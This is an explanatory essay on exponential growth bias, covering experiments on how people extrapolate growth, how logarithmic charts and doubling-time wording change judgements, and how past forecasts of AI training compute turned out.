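Everyone estimates the first year correctly because there is nothing to compound yet, but errors compound after that. In the long run, a person with an α of 0.53 estimates as if training compute grew 2.59x a year, doubling every 8.7 months instead of every 6.0. Even someone with an α of 0.9 would estimate 695x growth after five years, which is about a third too low.

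These figures are illustrations rather than predictions. Levy and Tasoff estimated α from questions about financial assets, and the same person might do better or worse with something that grows 300% a year. The model's result also depends on how a person thinks of the growth. Someone with an α of 0 would estimate 16x after five years if they think of it as 300% a year, but 11x if they think of it as ten doublings.

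Levy and Tasoff prefer their model to Wagenaar and Sagaria's partly because the older one implies errors even after a single period. It also can't represent a person who treats compound interest exactly as simple interest, as a third of Levy and Tasoff's sample did. But the older model was designed for a different task, in which participants see only a series of numbers. They have to work out the growth rate themselves, so they can get even the next value wrong.

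### Straight lines and other curves

The simplest explanation for the bias is that people project growth in a straight line. This describes the third of Americans with an α of 0 fairly well, but not the rest.

Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people extrapolate linearly by using series that fall exponentially. Linear extrapolation underestimates a rising exponential, but it predicts too fast a drop for a falling one, because the true curve flattens as it approaches zero. In the series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, the last step is a fall of 694, so repeating it gives −291 for the following year.

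In one experiment, 35 students at the University of Utrecht saw 21 falling series and had 30 seconds for each. One group predicted the value five years later, and the other predicted when the series would reach a given level. People did much better than with rising series. In the first group, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students gave roughly correct answers. For steep declines, the remaining errors were mostly from expecting too slow a fall, which linear extrapolation can't explain.

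The evidence is less clear for slow declines. At the slowest rate in the experiment, 61% of the last value should remain after five years, while linear extrapolation gives 47%. The parameters that Timmers and Wagenaar fitted for the median student imply an answer of about 50%. People may therefore extrapolate almost linearly when that gives a sensible result, and use another method when it doesn't.

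The psychologist Gregory Jones proposed that people fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as t² and t³. He defended this view again in *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984), which reanalyses another researcher's experiment. Polynomials can bend upward, but exponential growth eventually overtakes them. If training compute goes from 1 to 4 to 16 in two years, the simplest polynomial through these points is a quadratic, which gives 37, 67 and 106 for the next three years. Its five-year estimate of 106x is close to the 124x from compounding with an α of 0.53, so a single answer of "about a hundred times" is consistent with either method.

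The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when people see more data. If people extrapolate with a polynomial, extra data points should raise their estimates, because a polynomial needs more terms to pass through more points, and these terms make it rise faster. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978). They split 128 psychology students at Leiden into seven groups and showed each group series with three, five or seven data points. The series from 3 to 148, for example, appeared as 3, 20, 148 or as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The students had 20 seconds to extrapolate each one.

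| Data points shown | Simplest polynomial | Typical answer | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 | about 8,100 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 | about 8,100 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 | about 8,100 |

(The typical answers come from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' estimates.)

The polynomial predicts the students' answers well when there are three points. But adding points lowered their estimates, whereas the polynomial theory predicts much higher ones. Repeating the last step doesn't explain this either, because it gives values that rise too, from 404 to 520 to 580. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the points are closer together. They had already seen the same effect in experiments without numbers.

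More recent work has revived a version of the polynomial theory. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene asked 521 people to extrapolate scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, apparently because they mistook the curve for a quadratic. Estimates of training compute are also noisy, often off by a factor of three or more, so this result may be the most relevant to someone reading a chart of AI models.

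### Anchors and mental arithmetic

Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and don't move far enough away from it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by giving people a few seconds to estimate either 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product in reverse order. The median estimate was 512 for the rising order and 2,250 for the falling one. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to multiply the first few numbers and then adjust the result upward by too little.

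Anchoring helps to explain why falling series are easier to estimate. By the time a falling series reaches 403, it has covered most of the distance to its final value, so an estimate close to the latest number is not far off. In a rising series, almost all the growth is still to come. Training compute is a rising series, so the compute used for today's largest model is a very low anchor for estimating what the largest model will use five years from now.

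But anchoring explains little about how people get from the anchor to their answer. Wagenaar and Timmers report that in earlier experiments, people who extrapolated one year at a time used the same multiplier at every step, and their β was no better than when they extrapolated the whole period at once. Someone adding a fixed amount would have used a smaller multiplier each year. These participants understood that the series grew by multiplication but greatly underestimated the factor.

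Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain that error, because working in small steps should have made the arithmetic easier. This difficulty matters more when people know the growth rate. People don't have to discover a pattern to work out Tversky and Kahneman's product, but they still can't compute it in a few seconds. Yet Levy and Tasoff's participants were badly biased even though they were allowed to use calculators, though nobody knows how many used them.

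*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separates arithmetic problems from conceptual ones. A calculator helps someone who knows that the right calculation is 4^5, but not someone who thinks it is 1 + 5 × 3.

Together, the experiments suggest that the main source of error depends on the task. People who see only past values tend to underestimate the growth factor, and people who know the factor tend to apply it incorrectly. In discussions of AI, someone looking at the compute figures for a few models has to estimate the growth factor, while someone who reads that compute grows 4x a year has to apply it.

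### Education, experience and confidence

Education protects people from this bias less than one might expect. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and either education or age in their American sample. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites evidence of the bias even among people with advanced mathematical training. A mathematician with pen and paper would get 4^5 right, but the experiments concern what people do when they judge by intuition or don't notice that they need to calculate.

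Experience with growth has a modest effect. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's data, it mainly raised k, the willingness to give large numbers, and hardly changed people's sensitivity to the growth rate. Experienced people would therefore give higher answers for fast and slow growth alike. This improves their average accuracy, since most people's answers are too low, but it doesn't help them tell 3x a year from 5x. Levy and Tasoff found no sign that people learned from managing a simulated lifetime of income and spending, even though many overspent early and went bankrupt.

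People could avoid many of these errors by asking for help, but they often don't realise that they need it. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) gave 96 students 32 questions about growing assets to answer without calculators or phones. The computer picked one question for payment. A perfect answer earned $25, and an answer 50% too high or too low earned nothing.

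Before giving a final answer, the students said how much they would pay to see the correct one. Students who worked without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth about $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and those who understood compounding least tended to be the most overconfident.

Low offers could also reflect confusion about the bidding procedure, but the students had to pass a test on it first. The example in that test had a correct bid of $15.50, which should have encouraged them to offer more. Levy and Tasoff point out that anyone who disliked risk should have paid extra for a guaranteed result.

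The students offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, but using it didn't significantly improve their answers. This supports Cordes and colleagues' distinction between arithmetic and conceptual errors. In their experiment, the amount people would pay for help with arithmetic was only weakly related to how much it would have helped them.

### What happens when people get a warning

The early studies found the bias hard to correct. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could study it using a case of exponential growth that nearly everyone was following. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when known US cases were doubling about every three days.

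In the first experiment, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. People who flatten an exponential curve can therefore overestimate the past as well as underestimate the future. Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did, which suggests that the errors came partly from what people had heard about the virus, not only from a general inability to calculate compound growth.

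In the second experiment, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth in cases, and that the number was doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more than the other participants' estimates but were still too flat. They also expressed more support for social distancing. Because the warning both described the mistake and gave the growth rate, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

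The third experiment avoids this problem. Everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. The correct answer was 32 times the current number, because 15 days is five doublings. Half the participants estimated the number for every third day up to day 15, while the others estimated only the final number. Working in steps raised the final estimates by 173%, to about 2.7 times those of the other group. Even an increase this large needn't make people accurate. If the direct estimates had assumed linear growth, they would have been 6 times the current number, and a 2.7-fold increase would have brought them to only about 16 times.

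This seems to contradict the earlier finding that extrapolating year by year doesn't help. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to understand exponential growth because the virus was so prominent and threatening. A simpler possibility is that the 2020 task was easier. Participants in the older experiments had to infer the growth factor, and working in steps may have only made them apply the wrong factor several times. Participants in 2020 knew the doubling time, and each step matched one doubling, so they only had to double the previous number.

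The same method works for training compute. A reader who knows that compute grows 4x a year can write down 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 instead of guessing the five-year figure. But any error in the assumed growth rate also compounds each year.

### When people overestimate growth

Neglecting compounding can also lead people to overestimate growth. An asset that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends up 1% below where it started, but many people think the two changes cancel out. Levy and Tasoff found that people estimating an average growth rate lean towards the arithmetic mean, which is too high whenever the rate varies.

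The arithmetic mean of yearly growth factors can greatly overstate growth when growth is erratic. The median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold in 2024 and 1.35-fold in 2025, or about 65-fold over the two years. The arithmetic mean of those factors is 24.7, and two years of growth at that rate would be a 609-fold increase. The correct average is the geometric mean, about 8.0x a year.

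People can also expect growth to accelerate when there is no good reason for it to. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2013), by Andreas Hüsler, Didier Sornette and Cars Hommes, analyses a laboratory market in which participants repeatedly predicted the price of an asset. The actual price depended on their average prediction, so if everyone predicted a higher price, the price rose, which seemed to confirm their predictions.

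Hüsler and colleagues found that the resulting bubbles tended to grow faster than exponentially. Participants expected larger percentage gains as the price got higher. If they had expected the recent percentage gain to repeat, the price would have grown exponentially. Suppose people expect a gain of 10% when the price is 100 and 20% when it is 200. The growth rate then doubles whenever the price does, as in hyperbolic growth. Such growth can't continue forever, and in a market it can end in a crash.

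This is consistent with exponential growth bias because the tasks are different. In the market, participants predicted prices only a short way ahead, so they hardly had to compound. Their mistake was to expect too high a growth rate, while the savers in Levy and Tasoff's experiments knew the rate but compounded it incorrectly. One person could make both mistakes, for example by wrongly believing that AI progress is accelerating and still underestimating how much growth a steady 4x a year would produce.

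The market experiment also differs from the others because the predictions affected the outcome, whereas predictions about duckweed don't change how fast it grows. Training compute is somewhere in between. Investors who expect AI to grow quickly will pay for larger data centres, and the resulting growth can strengthen their confidence. But a higher forecast can raise a price at once, while more compute requires chips and electricity. The market experiment shows that expectations can produce super-exponential growth for a while, but it doesn't show that they have done so in AI.

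### Double exponentials and AI compute

None of these experiments asked people to judge AI training compute or a double exponential series. The bias probably applies to compute too, since it appears with numbers, money, plants and viruses. Its size is harder to guess, because compute has been quadrupling in about a year, much faster than savings usually grow, and because people who follow AI may have learned to expect large numbers.

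Someone who compounds the first year's growth correctly will still predict far too little if the growth is double exponential, because the growth factor itself keeps rising. An experiment on such a series would have to distinguish people who compound badly from those who compound well but assume a constant rate.

Existing research also can't explain why people call the growth of AI "double exponential" when the data don't support it. Underestimating exponential growth might contribute to the mistake. A person with an α of 0.53 who expects 4x growth a year predicts 9.5-fold growth over two years and then sees 16-fold, about 1.7 times as much. The same surprise will recur every two years, even though the growth rate never changes. After a few surprises, the person might conclude that growth is speeding up. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by showing people steady exponential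 growth in stages, recording their predictions, and asking them each time whether the growth rate had changed.

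## How charts and units change the judgement

People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they judge it unaided, but readers of AI news usually see a chart, nearly always with a logarithmic axis, or a phrase such as "5x a year". Experiments with ecologists and with readers of pandemic news show that the choice of axis and wording changes how well people understand growth, though not always in the expected direction.

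### What a logarithmic axis shows and hides

Analysts prefer a logarithmic axis because growth at a constant percentage rate appears on it as a straight line, and changes of pace, such as the slowdown around 2018, appear as bends. On a linear chart one metre tall with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3 and every earlier model would be less than a millimetre above the bottom, so the slowdown would be invisible.

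Readers can't judge amounts by eye on a logarithmic axis. If a metre-tall chart covers the thirty doublings from AlexNet to Grok 4, each doubling takes up 3.3 centimetres. The first added 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and the last added 2.5 × 10^26, but they look the same size. The last doubling added about as much as the previous twenty-nine combined, which raised training compute from 4.7 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

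Differences between recent models can therefore look trivial. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts it only 1.7 centimetres below Grok 4, yet the difference in compute could train GPT-4 seven times.

### Why growth always seems to have just taken off

A linear chart shows amounts correctly but gives a false impression of when growth took off. Suppose compute grows exactly 5x a year. Wherever the chart ends, the value one year earlier is at 20% of the final height and the value two years earlier is at 4%. The curve therefore seems to take off a year or two before the end. If someone redraws the chart five years later, the take-off also appears five years later.

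The real records show the same pattern. Each row below describes a linear chart one metre tall that ends with a record-setting model. The heights come from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Last model on the chart | Height of the record one year earlier | Height of the record two years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT (September 2016) | 4.5 cm | 0.8 cm |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 2.8 cm | 2.8 cm |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 9.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
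| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 10 cm | 4.2 cm |
| Smooth growth of 5x a year | 20 cm | 4 cm |

Actual compute records rise in jumps, and each of these charts ends on a jump, so the growth looks even more abrupt than smooth growth would. A reader in 2016, 2020, 2023 or 2025 could have concluded from the latest chart that something had just changed.

*Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, illustrates the effect with drops of water falling into an empty Olympic swimming pool. The number of drops doubles every ten seconds, and the pool overflows after six minutes. After five minutes, or thirty doublings, it is only about 1.5% full, and ten seconds before the end it is about half full. The size of the pool affects only when this happens, so a pool a thousand times smaller would seem to fill just as suddenly, but about 100 seconds earlier.

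### Scientists reading logarithmic charts

Even scientists, who often use logarithmic axes, can misread them. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports that 22% of the papers published in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 had at least one logarithmic axis. The researchers then surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, of whom 988 responded and 623 completed the survey. Each saw graphs of made-up animal populations at different distances from the edge of a habitat, with either linear or logarithmic axes chosen at random. By the researchers' overall measure, 93% interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones.

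People's difficulty with logarithmic scales depended on the question. In early results that Menge and colleagues presented at a 2017 conference, 98% to 99% of participants could tell on either scale whether a population was rising or falling. But on the logarithmic scale, only 32% could tell which of two populations changed more steeply, compared with 86% on the linear scale. Only 30% could tell whether a change was accelerating, constant or decelerating on the logarithmic scale, compared with 91% on the linear scale.

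These percentages don't apply directly to charts of training compute. Duncan Menge explains in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* that the survey used graphs with two logarithmic axes. Compute charts have an ordinary time axis, so a straight line on them means something different.

Still, the question about acceleration resembles one that causes confusion in discussions of AI. When compute grows 5x a year, the growth rate is constant while the amount added each year increases. A reader who sees a straight line on a log chart and calls the growth "steady" is right about the rate, and one who calls it "accelerating" may be right about the amount. They can easily misunderstand each other unless they say which they mean.

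People's confidence did not predict whether they understood the graphs, and Menge found no difference in understanding by age or career stage. One of the referees who rejected an earlier version of the paper had misread its axes as showing distances of 10^1 to 10^100 metres instead of 1 to 100 metres.

### Lay readers and pandemic charts

In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of the country's total COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. Half saw a linear axis and half a logarithmic one. They were asked whether deaths had increased more from 31 March to 6 April or from 6 to 12 April. On the linear graph, 84% answered correctly. On the logarithmic graph, only 41% did, which is worse than choosing between the two periods at random. With data on an invented infection,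 which nobody could know about from the news, 92% answered correctly on the linear graph and 10% on the logarithmic one.

This question is about amounts, so a linear axis suits it. Deaths were rising by more each week but by a smaller percentage, so the curve flattened on a logarithmic axis. Participants who judged by that slope would have been right about the growth rate but wrong about the number of deaths.

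*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) reports a fairer test, about rates, in which 384 people ranked three countries by how soon their cases would double. A logarithmic axis should make this easy, because cases double soonest in the country with the steepest line. Yet people who saw a logarithmic axis did no better or worse than those who saw a linear one. Untrained readers apparently don't get the main benefit that analysts get from a logarithmic chart.

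The evidence on predictions is mixed. Romano and colleagues asked people to predict the number of deaths a week later. In the linear group, 41% gave an estimate within a reasonable range, compared with 30% in the logarithmic group. *People Do Not Understand Logarithmic Graphs Used to Visualize COVID-19*, a summary by the same researchers, reports average predictions of 63,429 and 71,250. The actual number was 54,256, so both groups overestimated on average.

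Ryan and Evers showed 403 people 25 days of an invented outbreak that followed an exact exponential. People using the logarithmic graph only had to extend a straight line, but their predictions were slightly less accurate than those made from the linear graph. This result comes from an analysis that they chose after seeing the data, and the tests they had planned in advance found no significant difference. Most people underestimated growth on both graphs, and 72% of predictions were too low.

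Another pandemic experiment, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found instead that people were better at extrapolating growth of around 31% when the axis was logarithmic. Changing the range of the axis didn't affect their predictions. The first result fits the finding by Ciccione and colleagues that people extend straight lines accurately.

The conflict may come partly from the difficulty of reading numbers off a chart. Someone can extend a straight line perfectly by eye and then misread the height of the endpoint. Halfway between the marks for 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic axis is about 32,000, but many people would guess 55,000. The charts in *Is my visualization better than yours?* have small marks between the labelled values for this reason, and the paper describes them as especially important on the logarithmic version. The experiments also used different growth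 patterns, since real deaths in April 2020 were already slowing. A logarithmic axis should help most when growth is exponential and readers don't have to convert heights into amounts.

### From reading a chart to having an opinion

A logarithmic axis also makes growth feel slower. In one of Ryan and Evers's experiments, 265 people rated the growth of cases on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.3 for the linear graphs and 4.48 for the logarithmic ones. The effect on perceived danger was much smaller, 5.85 against 5.67, and people's plans to wear masks or keep their distance did not differ. In a larger experiment, the type of graph did affect these plans when people were asked whether they would do more or less than they were already doing.

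Romano and colleagues also report effects on policy preferences, but the evidence is weak. In a simple comparison, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, how long they would keep them closed, or how often they would wear a mask. Differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the graphs. The axis had strongly affected that understanding, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can produce misleading differences. A Canadian study, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, found no effect.

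A logarithmic chart of training compute probably makes the growth seem less dramatic to lay readers, but it may not change what they think governments or companies should do about it. Ryan and Evers showed some participants a video of under two minutes explaining logarithmic graphs, which reduced the gap in perceived growth but didn't close it.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The wording of a growth rate may be easier to fix than the axes of a chart. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested four ways of describing the same outbreak on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. In the outbreak, a country starts with 974 cases and, without countermeasures, reaches about a million in 30 days. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, others that they doubled every three days. Without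 a calculator, the students had to estimate either the number of cases after 30 days or the time until there were a million.

| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
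| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Doubling times probably help because they turn the problem into counting. If cases double every three days, thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply the cases by 1,024. With a daily growth rate of 26%, the student has to work out 1.26^30, which hardly anyone can do in their head.

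Asking about time instead of case numbers made an even larger difference. The students also estimated the benefit of measures that would slow growth to 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. These measures would prevent about 985,000 cases in the first 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 when growth was given as a daily rate and 82,000 when it was given as a doubling time. The measures would also delay the millionth case by 50 days, and the median estimates were 60 days with the daily rate and 50 days with the doubling time.

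The better wording clearly removed much of the systematic underestimation, but many students may still have been inaccurate. The median can be correct when answers that are too high and too low balance, and the shares in the table count only errors in one direction. Knowing about the bias did not have the same effect as the better wording. After estimating case numbers, more than 80% of the students thought that others had guessed too low, although most had just done so themselves.

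### The same wording for training compute

The nearest equivalent of "26% a day" is "training compute grows 400% a year". "Training compute doubles about every five months" is better. The common phrase "5x a year" falls between the two, because it at least describes the growth as multiplication. Switching from "5x" to a doubling time might therefore help readers less than it helped the Swiss students, who started from a percentage.

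At 5x a year, compute doubles about every 5.2 months and grows 3,125-fold in five years. Rounding the doubling time to five months raises the projected growth to 4,096-fold, about 31% more. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the growth rate itself, since 4x a year gives 1,024-fold growth over five years and 6x gives 7,776-fold.

A writer can ask when a training run will be 100 times larger than Grok 4's, instead of how much compute the largest run will use in five years. That takes about 34 months from Grok 4's release at 5x a year, or 40 months at 4x. People can picture a six-month difference more easily than the difference between 3,125-fold and 1,024-fold growth. Measuring in months also makes errors in compute estimates easier to interpret. At 5x a year, if an estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the model is about eight months ahead of or behind its apparent position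 on the trend.

Anyone paying for chips needs to know differences in compute as amounts, not just as months. A six-month delay sounds minor, but at 5x growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run more than doubles in that time.

### A way to present the trend

No single chart can do all of this. *Alternative graphical displays for the monitoring of epidemic outbreaks* reaches the same conclusion about epidemics, where readers also need to know both an outbreak's size and its growth rate. For training compute, the experiments support using a logarithmic chart for the long-term trend, with the doubling time written on the trend line, and a small linear chart for the most recent models. None of these studies tested that exact combination.

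For labels on a logarithmic chart, 84% of respondents in the ecologists' survey preferred ordinary values such as 1, 10 and 100 to their logarithms. Training compute figures are too long to write out in full, but the chart can use multiples of AlexNet's compute, such as 1x, 1,000x, 1 million x and 1 billion x. Small marks between the labels would help readers estimate values. The linear chart could start with GPT-4, and its caption should include a warning that an exponential curve always seems to rise suddenly near the end.

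The accompanying text could read: "The compute used to train the largest language models doubles about every five months. The latest doubling added as much as all the earlier growth combined. If the trend continues, the largest run in about three years will use 100 times as much compute as the largest today."

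## How forecasts of training compute have turned out

The largest recorded error in forecasting training compute is an overestimate that comes from extending the doubling time OpenAI reported in 2018. Some forecasts have been too low, as the experiments on exponential growth bias would suggest.

### Extending the 2018 trend

OpenAI's series ended in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, at about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 came out 65 months later. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model of March 2023 would have used

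1.4 × 10^23 × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the projection is 4,000 times too high. Rounding the doubling time explains little of the error. The caption of OpenAI's chart, which AI Impacts reproduces, gives a doubling time of 3.43 months, which OpenAI's text originally rounded to 3.5. Using 3.5 lowers the projection only to 5.5 × 10^28.

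The starting point matters much more. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) puts OpenAI's trend line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. Traced back to October 2017, the line is at about 36 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1,600. The line is probably so low because OpenAI's series also included much smaller systems. Extended to March 2023, it reaches about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is still 80 to 90 times too high but much closer than an extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero at the same growth rate.

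The projection is unreliable because it depends so heavily on one model, AlphaGo Zero. Changing the compute estimate for that model can even reverse the direction of the error. Epoch AI's lower estimate gives a doubling time of 5.8 months and a projection for March 2023 of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 14 times too low.

OpenAI did not publish any of these projections. It wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that growth could continue for several more years if companies had enough economic incentive. It also warned that past trends can't show how long it will last.

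One of OpenAI's supporting arguments, that absolute limits were "far away", shows how exponential growth misleads. OpenAI reasoned that the largest training runs used hardware costing only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. But at one doubling every 3.4 months, $5 million becomes $1 trillion after 17.6 doublings, or five years. Cheaper chips would have added less than a year.

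### When the old trend would have outgrown the economy

People disagreed from the start about what the 2018 trend meant. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, might plausibly arrive soon. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post, gives one reason for doubt, which it credits to Ryan Carey. Compute per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in the largest projects, which implies that it doubled every 14 to 42 months. Most of the growth in those projects therefore had to come from companies spending more.

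By 2021 the largest training runs had fallen well behind the trend. Alex Lyzhov counted less than one doubling in their compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

Lyzhov was right that the old trend was over, but anyone who extended the apparent stall would also have made a very inaccurate forecast. If compute had doubled every two years from GPT-3 onwards, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, 1/25 of what GPT-4 used.

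Lohn and Musser asked how long anyone could have paid for the 2018 trend. They used Google's advertised cloud prices and assumed that the chips ran at full speed, so that they would underestimate the costs if anything. At constant prices, the cost of the largest training run would have passed these landmarks:

| Landmark | Cost | When the trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
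| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as the same share of today's US economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US gross domestic product | – | June 2026 |

Falling prices barely change the date. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would exceed US economic output in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027. On the trend, compute doubles 3.5 times a year, and even the faster fall in prices offsets only half a doubling a year.

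The supply of chips would have run out at about the same time. Lohn and Musser calculated that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would need every GPU in every data centre for three years.

They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might have broken already, and their own figures suggest that it had. OpenAI counted a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and they counted a 600,000-fold increase from AlexNet to GPT-3, so the record for training compute had only doubled in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. They still described the 3.4-month doubling as "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. That description makes sense only against their lower trend line, on which GPT-3 was about eight months late.

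Lohn and Musser also expected AI progress to rely more on better algorithms and specific applications than on larger training runs. They said compute would keep growing, but they probably didn't expect the 1,600-fold increase between GPT-3 and Grok 4. An argument that growth of 11.5x a year can't last is weak evidence against growth of 4x or 5x. If the cost of a training run keeps rising 2.4x a year from GPT-4's cost of about $40 million, it won't exceed US output until the late 2030s.

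### A projection made afterwards

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis includes a more successful projection. It starts with GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and applies growth of 4x to 5x a year up to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the two largest models with training compute estimates at the time.

| Growth a year from GPT-3 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra (December 2023) |
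|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 4x | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5x | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

The estimates for both models lie between the 4x and 5x projections. But Epoch AI derived those growth rates from data up to May 2024, which included both models. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had to choose between 3.2x, the rate for notable models since 2010, and 6.9x, the rate for frontier models. The top and bottom rows of the table show the projections at these two rates. For GPT-4 they differ by a factor of nearly nine, though neither is off by much more than a factor of three.

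Grok 4 allows a fairer test, because xAI released it after Epoch AI had recommended 4x to 5x a year as a baseline for future growth. Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 4 came out 19 months later. Over that period the baseline gives 4.5 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10^26. However, this is only one model, and xAI was unusually quick to build a very large data centre. The same baseline gives 3 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but nobody can check this while developers keep the relevant figures secret.

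### Cotra's forecast for 2025

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published a report estimating when AI might transform the economy. It became known as "Bio Anchors" because it used facts about biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to guess how much training compute such an AI would need. To estimate when developers could afford that much, Cotra forecast spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress.

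Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Rose Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that this was consistent with the growth in spending implied by OpenAI's 2018 trend and with the resources of companies like Google. Cotra also thought the largest runs were probably secret and 2 to 8 times more expensive than the largest public ones.

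Her short-term forecasts now look too high. She thought it quite likely that a run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3, the largest known run of 2020, cost about $4.6 million. Secret runs could have met her thresholds, but nobody has reported one. In 2022, after technology shares fell sharply, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed somewhat less likely. A year later, $1 billion was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive run so far.

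But the forecast for 2025 itself was fairly good. Cotra's 2020 model assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, so the largest run would have used

$10^9 × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP,

compared with 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

Some of this agreement may be luck. GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023. If FLOP per dollar then rose 1.35x a year, Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, half of what Cotra expected. Her estimate of FLOP per dollar would also be too low by a similar factor, so the two errors would nearly cancel. At cloud rental prices, which are about twice as high, Grok 4 would have cost about $1 billion, and both of her estimates would be close to correct.

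Her 2022 update would have been less accurate. She raised the estimate to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar because newer chips were better, large companies got discounts, and developers were using their chips more efficiently. For the same billion-dollar run, that estimate would have implied nearly eight times Grok 4's compute.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments and could revise their answers until 31 October. Among other things, they forecast how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

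Hadshar's companion article, *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, gives median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The superforecasters' median was therefore too low more than a year before the deadline, and the experts' median allowed for no further growth. Training costs were rising 2.4x a year, so both forecasts were probably far too low by the end of 2024.

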